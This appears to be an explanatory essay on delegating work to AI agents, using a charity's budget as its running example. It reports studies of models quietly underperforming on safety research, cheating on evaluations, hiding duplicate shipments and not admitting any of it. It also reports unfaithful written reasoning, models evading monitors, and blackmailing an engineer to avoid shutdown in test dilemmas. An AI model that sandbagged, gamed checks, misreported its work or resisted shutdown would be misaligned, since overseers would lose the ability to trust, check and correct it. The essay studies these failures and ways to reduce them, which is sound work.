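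The study found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities. Excessive caution is the simplest explanation, partly because telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Marcus Williams, who worked on the study, as suggesting that the model finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Much safety research does look suspicious out of context, since it can involve training a model to escape a monitor. Neel Nanda, another safety researcher, replies that a well-behaved model would tell the user it did not want to help.

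Nanda's point is the important one for delegation. A model with scruples can be a better assistant than one without any, and a refusal does the user little harm because they can give the work to someone else. Hidden underperformance wastes the user's time and may lead them to conclude that the task is impossible. It may also account for some of the earlier finding that models do not use their full ability. Where the shortfall comes from an aim that competes with the user's goal, telling the model to try harder would be the wrong remedy.

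A user who suspects this can copy OpenAI's method by giving the same work to another model, or by describing the work neutrally, and comparing the results. It may also help to tell the model that it can openly refuse, although OpenAI's published results don't include a test of that.

### The limits of visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but their aims may not always appear there. In most of the sessions where staff noticed Astra's poor work, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it.

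A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In an older experiment, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These percentages may make the problem look worse than it is, because a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

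AISI found similar omissions when it tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers or probing the software that graded them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it, they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. Sometimes a model considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on training than on ability.

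Reading an agent's reasoning can make a judge model worse at catching violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed how many records this involved or why it happened. A plausible explanation may have persuaded the judge. To avoid that risk, Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations. In other experiments, seeing the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

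OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mainly when researchers instructed them to. In December 2026, AISI concluded more generally that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete basis for oversight. A worrying sentence in the log is still a good reason to investigate, but a reassuring one is much weaker evidence that the work is sound.

### Can training give a model better aims?

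If training can instil unwanted aims by accident, developers may be able to instil good ones on purpose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to do this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With a larger set of these examples, it fell to about 1%.

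The most interesting result came from training on conversations much less like the test. In these, a user described their own ethical dilemma and the AI, which had no tools and faced no dilemma itself, gave thoughtful advice. This training worked as well as the larger set of examples, with about 1/28 as much text. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

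Training the model on advice to other people evidently changed how it acted itself. The model trained this way also did best overall on a broader automated audit, but training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

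So training can shape aims that carry over to new situations, and explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to work better than showing the behaviour alone. One reason is that the same examples can fit more than one aim. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different values, depending on the descriptions of intended behaviour they had been given beforehand.

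The evidence is limited. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are now old, and fictional dilemmas are very different from tasks like preparing a budget. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude, which suggests that their good conduct depended partly on recognising the character they were trained to play. A low rate of misbehaviour could also mean that a model had learned which answer a test rewards. The advice conversations hardly resembled the test, so their success makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

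OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a similar problem. Training reduced hidden rule-breaking about thirtyfold, but a few serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested. Such training is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't justify removing permission limits or checks on delegated work.

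### Designs that limit a model's goals

Some researchers want to depend less on a model's aims. Eric Drexler argued in 2023 for giving models bounded roles and short tasks. One model proposes a plan, others criticise it, and people decide. Software then carries out the plan in small steps that people can revise. No single output has much power, so the arrangement can tolerate models that usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes. Long-term planning is still possible, because writing a ten-year plan can itself be a short task.

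The charity could use one conversation to list the staff costs, a second to look for costs missing from the list, and a third to write the page. The model wouldn't need a lasting goal or access to email in any of them. Much of the evidence on delegation supports this approach, including evidence that it helps to divide work into parts people can check and to start again in a clean conversation.

However, short tasks do not remove the aims a model acquired in training. Drexler started from the view that language models have no goals of their own, which fits base models best. Astra underperformed within individual coding tasks, and a narrower role might not have prevented that. The design also depends on criticism from models and approval from people, both imperfect checks, and someone has to brief the model in each new conversation.

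In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, and colleagues went further and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. It would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but take no actions. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

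Such a system could estimate the chance that a budget page leaves out a staff cost, but a person or an agent would still have to write the page. Used as a guardrail, the system would make an agent safer but would not replace it. The main uncertainty is whether developers can build one that is as capable as current models and has no hidden aims. Even a model that only answers questions can influence events through its answers, and anyone with a harness could turn it into an agent.

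The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more optimistic about agents. In 2023 they argued that agents built around language models are easier to align with human wishes, because software can store their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language. They reasoned that the user can state the goal in words instead of designing a numerical reward, which is easy to get wrong, and can read the stored text to understand what the agent does. They estimated that such agents should lower the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control over advanced AI about tenfold from an earlier estimate of roughly 10%.

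A goal file has a practical advantage because the officer can open it, see that it doesn't mention the vacancy and add a sentence about it. Readable notes also revealed that Grok 4.7 had decided to keep hiding duplicate shipments in the vending-machine simulation.

Their argument depends on the language model using the file's contents faithfully. In the experiments, o3 could recall that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty and still choose what it predicted the grader would reward. In the investment simulation, several models could read the correct goal but instead followed the record of an agent that was drifting from it.

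Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also claim that language agents can reliably tell an end from a means. They contrast these agents with older game-playing programs that learned to open chests with keys and then kept collecting keys they did not need. But the small OpenAI model in the maze experiment sometimes showed the same fault with a useless key. A user can inspect and correct a readable goal, but that goal doesn't reveal everything that guides the agent.

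### When delegation is reasonable despite different aims

People often delegate to others with different aims. A financial adviser may want fees the client would prefer not to pay, but can still be worth hiring. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply this reasoning to AI. Their model weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values match the user's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

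They first consider universal delegation, in which the user would let the agent make any decision at all. Even if the two share the same values, this requires what they call total trust:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t. If the officer learned that the agent expects the charity to have at least £10,000 left over this year, the officer would also have to expect at least £10,000. The same would have to be true for pension costs, donations and everything else on which a decision could depend.

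If the officer's and agent's values may differ, the condition is even stricter. For every pair of actions, if the officer would prefer one after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. A single exception breaks the condition, because some possible decision is a choice between those two actions. Universal delegation therefore requires nearly perfect agreement.

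Delegating one kind of task requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob can first learn one value that is not in the box. But he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. The table shows what Alice would receive on average.

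| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared her values | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own values | 1.92 |

Bob's information would gain Alice 0.33, but his different values would lose her 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If his values were slightly closer to hers or his information slightly better, she should delegate, even though they would still disagree about some boxes.

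Whether delegating helps can depend on which outcomes each party can reach, even when their knowledge and values are the same. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. Delegating to Bob raises Alice's average payoff from 0.67 to 1.90. Greater access can also make delegation worse, since an agent with an email tool can cause some much worse outcomes than an agent that can only read a workbook.

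The model can guide reasoning, but it can't be used to calculate a safe level of trust. It assumes that the user and the agent each have consistent beliefs and values and choose whatever they expect to be best, which isn't true of people or language models. The worked examples also cover only single decisions, while an agent makes hundreds in a row.

The paper's formal score also needs care, because it can make delegation look worthwhile when it loses money. When the agent accepts a good gamble, the score counts it both as a gain and as an avoided mistake. In one example, Bob charges Alice $50 for decisions that would earn her at most about $23 on average, yet by this score she should hire him. A plain average of the results would be a better guide.

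The general conclusion still fits the evidence on current models. An officer could reasonably let a model with imperfect aims list the staff costs from a copy of the workbook, because the model reads faster, its values have little influence on such a list, and a mistake can be corrected. The officer would need to trust the model's aims in decisions that nobody has foreseen before letting it run the charity's finances.

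Even for one kind of task, the officer has to estimate how the model will behave from its past behavior. Reward-seeking makes that harder, because a good record on checked work may not carry over to unchecked work. The officer should therefore randomly select which pages to check and not mention the selection in the prompt.
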